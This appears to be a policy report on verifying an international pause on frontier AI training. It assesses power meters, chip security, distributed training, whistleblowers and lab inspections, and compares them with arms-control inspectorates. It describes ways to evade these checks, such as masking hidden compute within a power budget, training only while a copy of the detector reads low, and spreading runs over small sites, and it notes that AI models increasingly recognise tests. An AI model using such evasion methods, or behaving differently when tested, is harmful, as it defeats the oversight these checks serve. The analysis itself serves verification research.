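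The scheme also assumes that it would be very hard to forge a transcript that leads to the same model, which Shavit thinks is true but does not prove. Many existing chips lack the security features he needs. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and he found no simple way to tell which jobs should leave copies. Until there is a simple way, he would exempt some chips from the scheme, but a cheat would want to train on those chips.

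The two sides would also need a computer that both trust to repeat the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even then, re-execution shows only that the declared work ran. To rule out other work on the same chips, monitors have to show that the declared work used nearly all of the site's computing capacity.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, ask how much undeclared work could escape a perfect power meter. They divide the energy a site uses into three parts:

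$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

$C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy used per operation of each kind, and $E_0$ is the energy used by everything else, such as idle power and cooling. Monitors can measure only the total energy, $E$. The operator can change the energy per operation, for example by choosing a different number format or voltage.

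Suppose that 100 declared operations could legitimately use between 80 and 120 units of energy. An operator who completes them with 80 units can use another 40 for hidden work without arousing suspicion, which is enough for 50 hidden operations at 0.8 units each.

Tests on Nvidia A100 chips showed that an operator could hide from a power meter work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, its readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A power meter alone is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit set in FLOP.

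Re-execution improves this considerably, because monitors can measure how much energy the declared work should use. In the most favourable case, the amount of hidden computation that the meter cannot rule out falls to 5.9 per cent. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that would still come to about $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations in three months, slightly more than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B. This is an upper limit, and an operator might struggle to train a model in small gaps between other jobs on thousands of chips. But monitors would probably need another method, such as limits on links, to be confident that no such training had happened.

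### Checks built into the chip

A chip that reliably recorded its own work would make many of these inferences unnecessary. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its system software is approved. That software can log what the chip does and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that the signature lets a verifier confirm that the log came from that chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could also issue certificates showing which code and data produced a given model.

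This works only if the owner cannot break the chip's security, and owners have unlimited physical access to their chips. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high official certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's secure computing technologies. Trusting the maker is also a problem, since the United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, and China chips from Nvidia. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

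Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data that the other party cannot see. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. Nvidia's H100 chip also has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them to find faults.

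Estimates of how long stronger checks would take vary widely. Ansari estimates that secure on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips, or five and a half to eight years in total. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about FlexHEG, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and monitors it, in a case that can destroy the chip if opened. They thought one version could be ready for existing chips in under two years, but in 2026 Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, among ideas that lack a working prototype. Harack and colleagues think simpler devices elsewhere in the data centre might take only several months.

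These estimates describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A small company might build a network tap in months. Convincing each of two rival governments that the other cannot defeat it would take much longer, and Harack and colleagues themselves allow several years for a complete system.

### Six layers

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using six sets of checks at once. The first uses security features in the chips. The next two use separate devices. One uses network taps, and the other combines sensors, such as power meters, with re-execution. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

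Each layer should eventually be able to verify the whole agreement on its own, including that there are no undeclared sites, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Suppose three layers each have a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance of escaping all three is $0.3^3$, or less than 3 per cent. But if there is also a 10 per cent chance that a common weakness defeats all three, the chance of escape rises to about 12 per cent. Adding more layers with the same weakness could not bring it below 10 per cent.

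For this reason, the differences between the layers matter more than how many there are. A flaw in a chip's security does not affect a power meter outside the building, and neither device depends on an engineer's willingness to talk. The layers that rely on people are less independent of one another, because a government that can keep its staff loyal and frightened will weaken all three. More layers also produce more false alarms. Three layers that each raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, would together raise one about 3 per cent of the time, unless monitors wait for a second layer to confirm the first.

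So far the design is mostly a research plan. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheaters could get around the chip features and outside devices until much more work is done. The personnel layers could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. The design covers only work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so a suspension that banned smaller runs would need other checks.

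### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Almost any check more demanding than a power switch faces the trade-off between access and secrecy that Vaynman and Volpe described. Vaynman and Andrew Coe, another political scientist, think this trade-off helps explain why arms control is so rare, according to a summary of their argument in War on the Rocks. Inspections can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war, and the danger is greatest where forbidden and permitted work happen together, as they can in a data centre.

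A sensor that can recognise training might also help a rival copy the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers recovered the design and weights of AI models from computers' physical emissions, and others in which researchers reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active.

Harack and colleagues reply that inspectors need only the result of the check. In their design, the owner's chips or network equipment produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code that ties the owner to specific data without revealing it. The owner then sends the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there check that the data matches the commitment and run the verifier's tests on it, without showing the data to the verifier or the tests to the owner. Baker and colleagues would limit the output to a few bits, such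 as a pass or a fail, so that it can reveal little other information.

War on the Rocks calls this requirement "filterability" and adds that the owner must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. It questions whether anyone has shown this to be possible against a determined state. It also argues that software that is better at finding forbidden training is better at extracting secrets from the same data. Even routine reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its computers are, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival could also store today's data and analyse it when it has better tools.

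This is a strong argument against giving inspectors raw recordings, but a weaker one against releasing only a pass or fail result. Better analysis may also allow monitors to collect less data. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their software worked almost as well after they reduced the number of measurements 256-fold, and the proposed site meter needs only two readings a second. An agreement could require sensors that physically cannot record more than the test needs. Inspectors would then have little to store, although the timing of the results might still reveal some information.

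A failed test has to be investigated, because the cause could be forbidden training, a broken sensor or permitted work that the owner did not declare, such as weather forecasting. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the site. The first few steps reveal more of what the owner wanted to keep secret. A higher false-alarm rate therefore means that honest owners have to give up secrets more often and that the agreement needs more inspectors.

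## Distributed training, post-training and research

The checks described so far work best on a large training run in one large data centre. A developer can instead spread the run over many small sites (distributed training), improve an existing model (post-training), or look for better algorithms (research). Post-training and research are hard to police because they look like permitted work or leave almost no trace. Distributed training makes even a large run harder to find, because each site may be too small to stand out in satellite images.

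### Spreading a run over small sites

Developers have good reasons to keep their chips together. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that centralised training relies on very fast links, identical chips and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. Even under these conditions, failures are common, and one can stall all the chips because they work in step. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

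Chips in a data centre share corrections after every batch of data, which would be far too slow over a household internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years this way. Researchers have therefore found ways for sites to communicate less. Each site independently trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then average their changes and continue training from the result.

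The copies diverge while they train separately, so the averaged model is worse than one trained at a single site. Epoch reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If this trend continued, $n$ sites would need about $n^{0.195}$ times as much computation as one site for the same result. That is 2.5 times as much for 100 sites and six times as much for 10,000. The operator also has to coordinate different kinds of machines, some of which will be slow or drop out.

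These losses would not stop a state with enough hidden chips from training a large model during a suspension. Suppose it had spread a million H100-equivalents across a hundred buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly that many would remain unaccounted for. By this rule, the chips would do the work of about 400,000 in one data centre. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is still more than $10^{27}$ FLOP in a hundred days, over a hundred times the European Union's threshold. The rule extrapolates from experiments with only a few sites, so the real loss could be much larger or smaller.

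Nobody has publicly trained a model on anything like this scale over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest attempt to date, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary connections by anyone who wanted to join. It used about an eightieth of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such projects used about 1,000 times less computation than frontier models. The projects' computation was growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to assemble enough chips this decade, though this would not limit a government that already owns them.

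Large companies have a different reason to distribute training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* proposes linking data centres in different regions because a single site may not get enough electricity. Satellites could still find these large data centres, but the companies would be improving methods that also work with smaller ones.

Ansari cites a more sweeping objection from the critic Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require controlling all such infrastructure. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and thinks large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. But even a widely distributed run needs AI chips, so chip accounting could still limit it.

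Private developers could also divide a run among several cloud companies, so that no single company sees a job large enough to report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that this would be hard to detect unless the cloud companies shared information, which a government can order only in its own country.

### MIRI's simulation

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) described a gap in the draft treaty's rule that owners must register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The draft already treated chips that work together over a network as one cluster, so it banned distributed training by unregistered sites. But inspectors who found one small site might be unable to show that it belonged to a larger network, and its owner could deny it. The drafters had assumed that ordinary internet connections were too slow for distributed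 training to matter.

MIRI's solution is to make owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule counted only speed, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay below the limit and still hold a large model. According to the April post, the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means that doing so would take five times as many sites.

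Rahman's full report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, appeared on 28 May 2026. It keeps the fivefold increase in sites but puts the added cost at roughly 50 per cent for a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP. The two cost figures may refer to runs of different sizes, but the later one is more specific and probably the better estimate.

Rahman built a simulator that extrapolates the losses measured in published experiments to larger runs. He assumed ordinary internet connections, sites below the 16-H100 limit and up to two years of training. He estimates that, without the memory rule, the hardware for an illegal run would cost $1.6 million at $10^{24}$ FLOP (the draft treaty's limit), about $31 million at $10^{25}$ and $3.8 billion at $10^{26}$. MIRI calls such costs "unappealing, but not prohibitive".

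An extra 50 per cent on $31 million would hardly deter a government. The larger number of sites matters more. At $10^{25}$ FLOP, the change raises the number from a few dozen to more than 150, and each site needs equipment, electricity and people to maintain it. The April post said the change closed the loophole, but the full report says it would make evasion more expensive and complex, not impossible.

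The report also distinguishes the size of a run from the quality of the model it produces. Small sites limit model size, so the operator trains a model that is too small on too much data. Rahman estimates that a distributed run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would produce a model only about as good as one from a well-planned run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in one data centre, roughly the compute used for GPT-4. His conclusion that distributed runs could match current frontier models therefore goes further than his figures support. He considers this quality adjustment too pessimistic for slightly undersized models, but the model in this example is severely undersized.

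The simulator relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies. Rahman extrapolates these results by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. He thinks the basic finding is robust but that precise values above $10^{26}$ FLOP are very uncertain. The finding is best supported at the lowest limit, because the Covenant project openly reached about half of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

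Rahman also rates possible countermeasures, based on his judgment rather than measurements. He expects little from monitoring internet traffic. He expects a chip registry with location checks to be highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, because a distributed run wastes computation and so needs more chips. He rates the memory limit and challenge inspections as moderately effective against both. Evidence at one site might lead inspectors to others, but runs that use newer training methods can continue after losing a site, so inspectors should visit all suspected sites at once.

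### Improving a model that already exists

Post-training starts from a base model that already has general knowledge of language, facts and code, so the developer does not have to repeat the training that produced it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) notes that post-training has generally used much less computation than pre-training, though this may change as developers put more computation into reinforcement learning.

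MIRI's draft treaty sets a lower limit for this kind of work, banning fine-tuning above $10^{23}$ FLOP, but even this limit is difficult to police. At 40 per cent utilisation, 128 H100s would reach $10^{23}$ FLOP in about 23 days, and 16 would take six months. Limits on the links between groups of chips would not stop the 128-chip cluster, and the 16-chip cluster is small enough to need no registration.

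Reinforcement learning also resembles permitted work, because the model spends much of the process attempting tasks. Epoch AI explains that making these attempts takes more chip time than using the results to adjust the model. In its INTELLECT-2 project, the company Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 separate machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines making the attempts used four times as much computation as those adjusting the parameters. Someone monitoring most of the project's computation would therefore have seen a model answering questions. Sensors that detect training could help only on the chips that made the adjustments.

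Inspectors could instead look for unexplained improvement. Scher suggests that independent testers evaluate models during a suspension, since improvement without a permitted reason would suggest a violation. Developers would have to hand over their models, and a state that had secretly improved one could withhold it. AI models are also getting better at recognising tests, and nobody can reliably predict how much a given change in training should improve a model. Scher therefore treats unexplained improvement as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

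Better post-training methods could also make a suspension less effective with little warning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contrasts steady improvement in algorithms, which governments could see coming, with a sudden advance in the use of fine-tuning or inference. The parties could exploit such an advance with base models they already had. The draft therefore argues for stopping before anyone trains a model that could automate AI research, because after that an agreement would have to control inference too.

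### Research on a few chips

Research on algorithms can need even less computation. Barnett estimated the computation used in the original experiments behind 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Nine needed almost no computation in total, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. Eight H100s are half the number at which MIRI's draft would require owners to register their chips, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

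The study counts only published successes. Including failed experiments would raise the amount of computation, although researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement grew by a factor of about two and a half each year. If the trends continued, the typical innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s. A cap on hardware might then slow research much more than it would have in the past.

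Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers may need a big training run to find out which ones still work. A secret laboratory could therefore generate new ideas more easily than it could test them at scale. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, a group small enough to monitor. He guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would reduce research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

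Both advantages would shrink if AI systems did most of the research. A state would need few experts and could run as many copies of a capable model as its chips allowed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds no fundamental reason why limiting the links between chips, or regularly wiping their memory, would slow research once AI could quickly create new algorithms.

### Twenty-eight ways to check research

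Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research. He groups them by target: eight for covert projects, twelve for declared organisations, five for the use of declared chips and three for preventing the spread of capable models or methods. He notes that five of the 28, such as public statements by leaders that secret research is a serious offence, are not verification in the usual sense.

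Negotiators also need to know what access each mechanism requires and how soon it could start, so the table sorts all 28 by both. Some placements are debatable because Scher says which mechanisms are generally easy or difficult but does not grade each one.

| Access needed | Could start soon | Needs new rules or adapted tools | Needs research first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None inside the organisation | Whistleblower channels; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; sting operations; statements by leaders | | |
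| Staff, documents or occasional visits | Interviews; signed statements from several employees; education for researchers; records kept for inspectors | International search warrants; registration of research plans; review before publication | Better lie detection |
| Continuous access to the organisation | Resident auditors | Monitoring software on work devices; controlled workplaces; preventing the spread of capable models; protecting algorithms and data | AI-assisted code review; tests for unexplained gains in capability |
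| Chips, training runs or chip companies | | Monitoring chip design tools; monitoring chip production | Reviewing training methods; monitoring inference content; reviewing training data; detecting experiments on chips; allowing only approved models; preventing the development of models that can do AI research |

All ten mechanisms in the first column depend on people, and none can show what a chip is computing. This makes them quick to introduce but easier for a disciplined government to resist. Signed statements, for example, cost almost nothing and would make an honest company check its own work, but they would not stop a competent cheat.

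One of the slower mechanisms is meant to address small secret laboratories. Inspectors would review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that were unknown when the suspension began. A secret laboratory might invent such a method on a few chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it. If most large clusters were monitored, the review could expose the research or at least prevent the method's large-scale use. The review would fail if the state had enough hidden chips to use the method at scale.

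Scher also favours AI systems that search code and inference content for forbidden research and call in human inspectors only when the search finds something. Companies already use similar systems to find software faults and prohibited uses. Inspectors would have to ensure that all relevant work went through the review and that nobody could trick the system. Scher warns that without strong safeguards, governments could use some of these mechanisms for surveillance or political repression.

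### What a whistleblower could add

Forbidden and permitted experiments often differ only in their purpose, which a researcher can explain. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families. He also recommends rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this model to reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes a similar scheme for unauthorised training runs.

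The chance that someone comes forward depends heavily on how many people know. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $r$ of reporting the project in any year, the chance of at least one report in $T$ years is

$$p = 1 - (1-r)^{nT}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 per cent and the project lasts two years, a distributed training network with 300 staff would have a 95 per cent chance of exposure. A research group of 30 would have a 26 per cent chance, and a group of five supervising AI systems that did the research would have only a 5 per cent chance. Whistleblowers are therefore much better protection against large distributed runs than against small research projects, and automating the research would weaken that protection further.

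The value of $r$ is invented, and in a secret state project the chances would not be independent, because the government would choose and watch its staff. Rahman rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as high against private groups but low against states. They are still worth setting up early, because they need no new technology and no access to the other side's laboratories.

### Inspectors inside whole laboratories

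Under the proposal from AI Frontiers, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's laboratories, with access to nearly everything a leading AI company does. In this "whole-lab inspection", they could read but not change internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. According to the article, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of their experiments, so they would mainly have to share what they collect.

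Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most computation and check whether each one was research on better AI. They could limit how long AI agents work without supervision and how much inference a company uses internally. For post-training, they could see which skills the training data targeted, allow work on safety or medicine, and stop a model's release if its general abilities had improved too much. Power-cable sensors could not support rules this detailed, so the proposal is the strongest available option for post-training and research at declared companies.

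It relies on several assumptions, the first being that the companies' records are complete. The inspectors would depend partly on systems run by the organisation they were checking, and a company with its government's help could keep some work out of the logs. Having inspectors on site would make this harder, especially for a large project with many employees.

The proposal also assumes that governments will accept the loss of secrets. AI Frontiers argues that they would lose little, because staff move between companies and a determined state can already steal much of what it wants. This may be true today, but a rival with official access to all of a company's code would learn more, with less effort, than one that had to steal it. The access would also conflict with another of Scher's mechanisms, stopping algorithms from spreading, because each side could leave the suspension with the other's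 best methods.

Most importantly, inspectors must visit the laboratories that matter. When the AI Frontiers proposal was shared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that a classified laboratory would not admit inspectors and that national security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply in the AI Frontiers discussion was that chip accounting would reveal whether a secret site could have enough chips to matter. If a state refused access to a known site, others could respond with pressure or even sabotage, as they have with suspected nuclear enrichment plants.

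The reply is fairly convincing for a secret laboratory that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. It is much weaker for one that needs eight, or even a thousand, because no realistic count of the world's chips could rule out a hidden laboratory that small. Threats also work only against sites that someone has found, and sabotage between two nuclear powers could be more dangerous than the violation. Whole-lab inspection would still make secret research harder by keeping declared companies' staff and large clusters out of it. A state would have to assemble a separate team and test its ideas on hidden chips.

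## How proven AI detection is beside other monitored activities

Researchers have published encouraging results for several ways of detecting AI training, but in most cases the people who devised a method also tested it. Inspectors in other fields have spent decades trying to detect activities that states were hiding, and some of their methods failed. Their experience helps show how far a government could rely on AI detection today.

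### What counts as proof

A trustworthy detection method uses a well-understood physical signal and has been calibrated against events of known type and size. It has passed blind trials, in which the people looking for a violation do not know whether there is one. Its rates of missed violations and false alarms are public. A standing organisation runs it, because equipment and skills deteriorate between crises. It also has a documented record of monitoring real states, including the times it failed.

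Small trials prove little. If a method gives the right answer in all of $n$ independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its true success rate is at least

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Six correct answers out of six show a success rate of at least 61 per cent. A method needs 59 trials without a miss to show that it catches at least 95 per cent of violations, and 299 trials without a false alarm to show a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. No inspectorate has 59 real violations to learn from, so most of the evidence has to come from calibration and deliberate tests.

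### Nuclear explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs the best-proven system. Its network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) lists about 90 per cent of them as operating. Seismologists can calibrate their methods against past underground tests and frequent earthquakes.

The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to its *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the first, in October 2006, although it was small and only 60 per cent of the network was working. Scoop's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009) gives the magnitude of the first test as 4.1 and that of the second, in 2009, as 4.52. More than 100 stations contributed data on the largest test, in 2017.

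Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but not that the explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explains that monitors need to find matching radioactivity in the air to confirm that. After North Korea's 2006 test, a station in Canada, 7,500 km away, picked up radioactive xenon within two weeks. CTBTO (2013) did not report a match for the February 2013 test until 23 April, ten weeks later. The organisation's summary mentions no such finding for the other four tests. Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs* (2017) notes that much depends on whether the underground cavity leaks or collapses. The missing xenon hardly mattered because North Korea announced its tests, but a state that denied testing could exploit the doubt.

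Estimates of an explosion's size are even less certain. The CTBTO revised the magnitude of North Korea's 2017 nuclear test from 5.8 to 6.1, which more than doubles the implied yield. A magnitude of 6.1 would mean about 160 kilotons by the formula for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk and about 490 kilotons by the formula for Nevada. Neither formula was made for North Korean rock, and no outsider has measured an explosion of known yield there.

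The six detections are also little evidence of how well monitoring would catch a state that tries to hide its tests, since all six tests took place at one known site. Seismologists found no signal from two explosions, both below one kiloton, that India announced on 13 May 1998. The instruments were meant to detect explosions of about a kiloton or more, so this is unsurprising, but it shows that a detection limit matters in practice. The CTBTO has also rehearsed on-site inspections, most ambitiously in Jordan in 2014, where inspectors searched for traces of a simulated test.

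### Nuclear material and missiles

The IAEA has the most explicit targets of any inspectorate. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within a month for material that needs little further processing, three months for material still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. In 1977, the advisory group proposed a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection with fewer than 5 per cent false alarms.

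These goals can be impossible to meet at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error in measuring that flow would be 80 kg, ten times the quantity that matters. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with cameras, seals and sensors. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026).

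The agency has done well with material that states have declared. In 1992 its laboratories analysed samples from North Korea and found that the government had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It has done much worse with secret programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the agency regularly visited. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Libya gave up a secret programme in 2003, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 before the agency knew of it. Since 1997, states have been able to grant inspectors wider access, including the right to take environmental samples, but they may refuse.

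Missile silos are much easier to find because they are large and cannot move. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 also covered mobile missiles, so it required far more access. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

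Without that access, mobile launchers are hard to catch. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's Scud launchers for weeks in 1991 without a confirmed kill. In 2014, thirteen years after the INF Treaty's inspections ended, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the evidence came from American intelligence, which other governments could not fully check.

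Missile treaties also made detection easier by restricting concealment. In a database of 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment, all of them in bilateral treaties. The United States and China could adopt similar clauses for data centres, such as a ban on false roofs over cooling equipment, which would make such a roof a violation even if nobody could prove what was under it.

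### Chemical and biological weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an excellent record with declared weapons. Its members have destroyed all 72,304 tons they declared, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

The OPCW's laboratory tests are also the closest thing in arms control to routine blind trials. Laboratories have to identify chemicals in test samples without knowing what is there, and the results of each round determine which laboratories may analyse real evidence. In March 2026 the OPCW issued its evaluation of the 58th round for environmental samples. Thirteen inspectors also practised investigations with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025.

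Challenge inspections have a much weaker record. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. In the convention's early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors might also have trouble arriving on time, because 51 of 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies.

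Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states avoid requesting challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron. They suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This would remove the diplomatic obstacle, but the detection method would need to produce very few false alarms before it could be trusted to trigger inspections of a rival's data centre.

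Syria shows how much can escape inspectors even inside a member state. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW had doubted the declaration for years, but made real progress only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that inspectors had since visited 20 locations and collected 19 samples and thousands of documents. Many of the suspected sites may turn out to be innocent, since the 2025 visits identified only about two that Syria might have to declare. But The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the inspectors and the new government had found large quantities of undeclared weapons.

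According to the same article, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues, and planned to pause operations in December. An AI inspectorate that depended on contributions from the two countries it inspected would be at least as vulnerable.

Biological weapons have no comparable inspectorate, and an outbreak may be natural, so it is not clear evidence of an attack. The UN Secretary-General can order an investigation of alleged use. IDSA (2025), an Indian defence institute, describes a full-scale exercise in Berlin in 2022 in which a team investigated a fictitious outbreak of plague. But investigating an attack is different from finding a secret programme before it is ready.

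The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. If each worker had independently had even a 0.5 per cent chance of speaking out in any year, the secret would have lasted a few days or weeks, but it lasted for years. AI agreements that rely on whistleblowers could fail in the same way.

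### Large AI training runs

Finding a large data centre resembles finding a missile silo. The signal, waste heat, is well understood. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cooling towers that make large sites conspicuous are economical only above 5 to 10 MW, which fits the results of Clymer's classifier. Apart from Epoch AI's comparisons with permits, only one open study has tested the method, and nobody has tried it on owners who were hiding their data centres.

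A blind trial of satellite detection would be cheap. A government could choose a region, withhold its list of data centres, and ask analysts to find every site above 10 MW from satellite images. Their misses and false alarms would give an error rate for undisguised sites within weeks. Testing concealment would cost more, because it would require disguising a few real data centres.

Detecting that a site is training is harder, though training also produces a real physical signal. Kimpson and colleagues point out that power rises and falls enough during training for data-centre and grid operators to treat it as an engineering problem. Detecting training also has more published error rates than most arms control does. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, detected between 94 and 100 per cent of undisguised training, but on a single chip. The figures for whole sites come from simulations.

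The tests against disguised training were not blind either, because Rahman and Tajdari improved the detector and then looked for ways around it themselves. In one of their evasions, the operator ran a copy of the detector and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30 per cent. A government that helped negotiate the monitoring system would probably know enough to try the same thing, so a realistic trial should give the attackers full access to the software.

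Proving the low error rates claimed for whole sites would take a lot of data. By the rule above, confirming the site meter's simulated false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent a day would take 2,995 days of permitted work without a false alarm. That is more than eight years at one site, or a month at a hundred. Days at the same site are also not fully independent. The trial is feasible, but only if companies that own many data centres cooperate.

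Measuring the size of a run is the least proven task. Uncertainty about chip utilisation alone changes the estimate by a factor of three, roughly the gap between the two yield estimates for North Korea's 2017 test. The Joint Verification Experiment reduced this kind of uncertainty for nuclear tests. AI companies could do the same by training a model of known size in a monitored data centre while outsiders try to measure the run.

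Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* names that experiment as a model. Amodo, a hardware firm that provided the chip and sensors for Kimpson's measurements, is building a pilot re-execution system on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the closest thing to a blind trial. Lucid, a start-up, is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. An independent team of attackers chooses the tests without showing them to Lucid in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails.

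The attackers will try to forge power readings, fake the chips' signed reports and send data through hidden channels. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. This would be a great improvement on a factor of three, but the target refers to standard benchmarks, and a cheating operator might cause a larger error. Lucid gives the project 18 months, and no results appear to have come out by December 2026.

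Sixteen chips are also very few. Colossus 2 has nearly 70,000 times their computing capacity, and Lucid Computing concedes that extending the system to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem. Lucid also cites a progress review by Amodo that ranks testing against attackers among the least developed parts of the field. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, but they have little reason to exaggerate how far behind their own work is.

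### The ratings

| Activity | Understood signal | Calibration | Blind trials | Published error rates | Standing organisation | Record against real states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions | Yes | Extensive | Field exercises | Detection limits | Yes, though the treaty is not in force | Six of six North Korean tests detected; two small Indian ones not |
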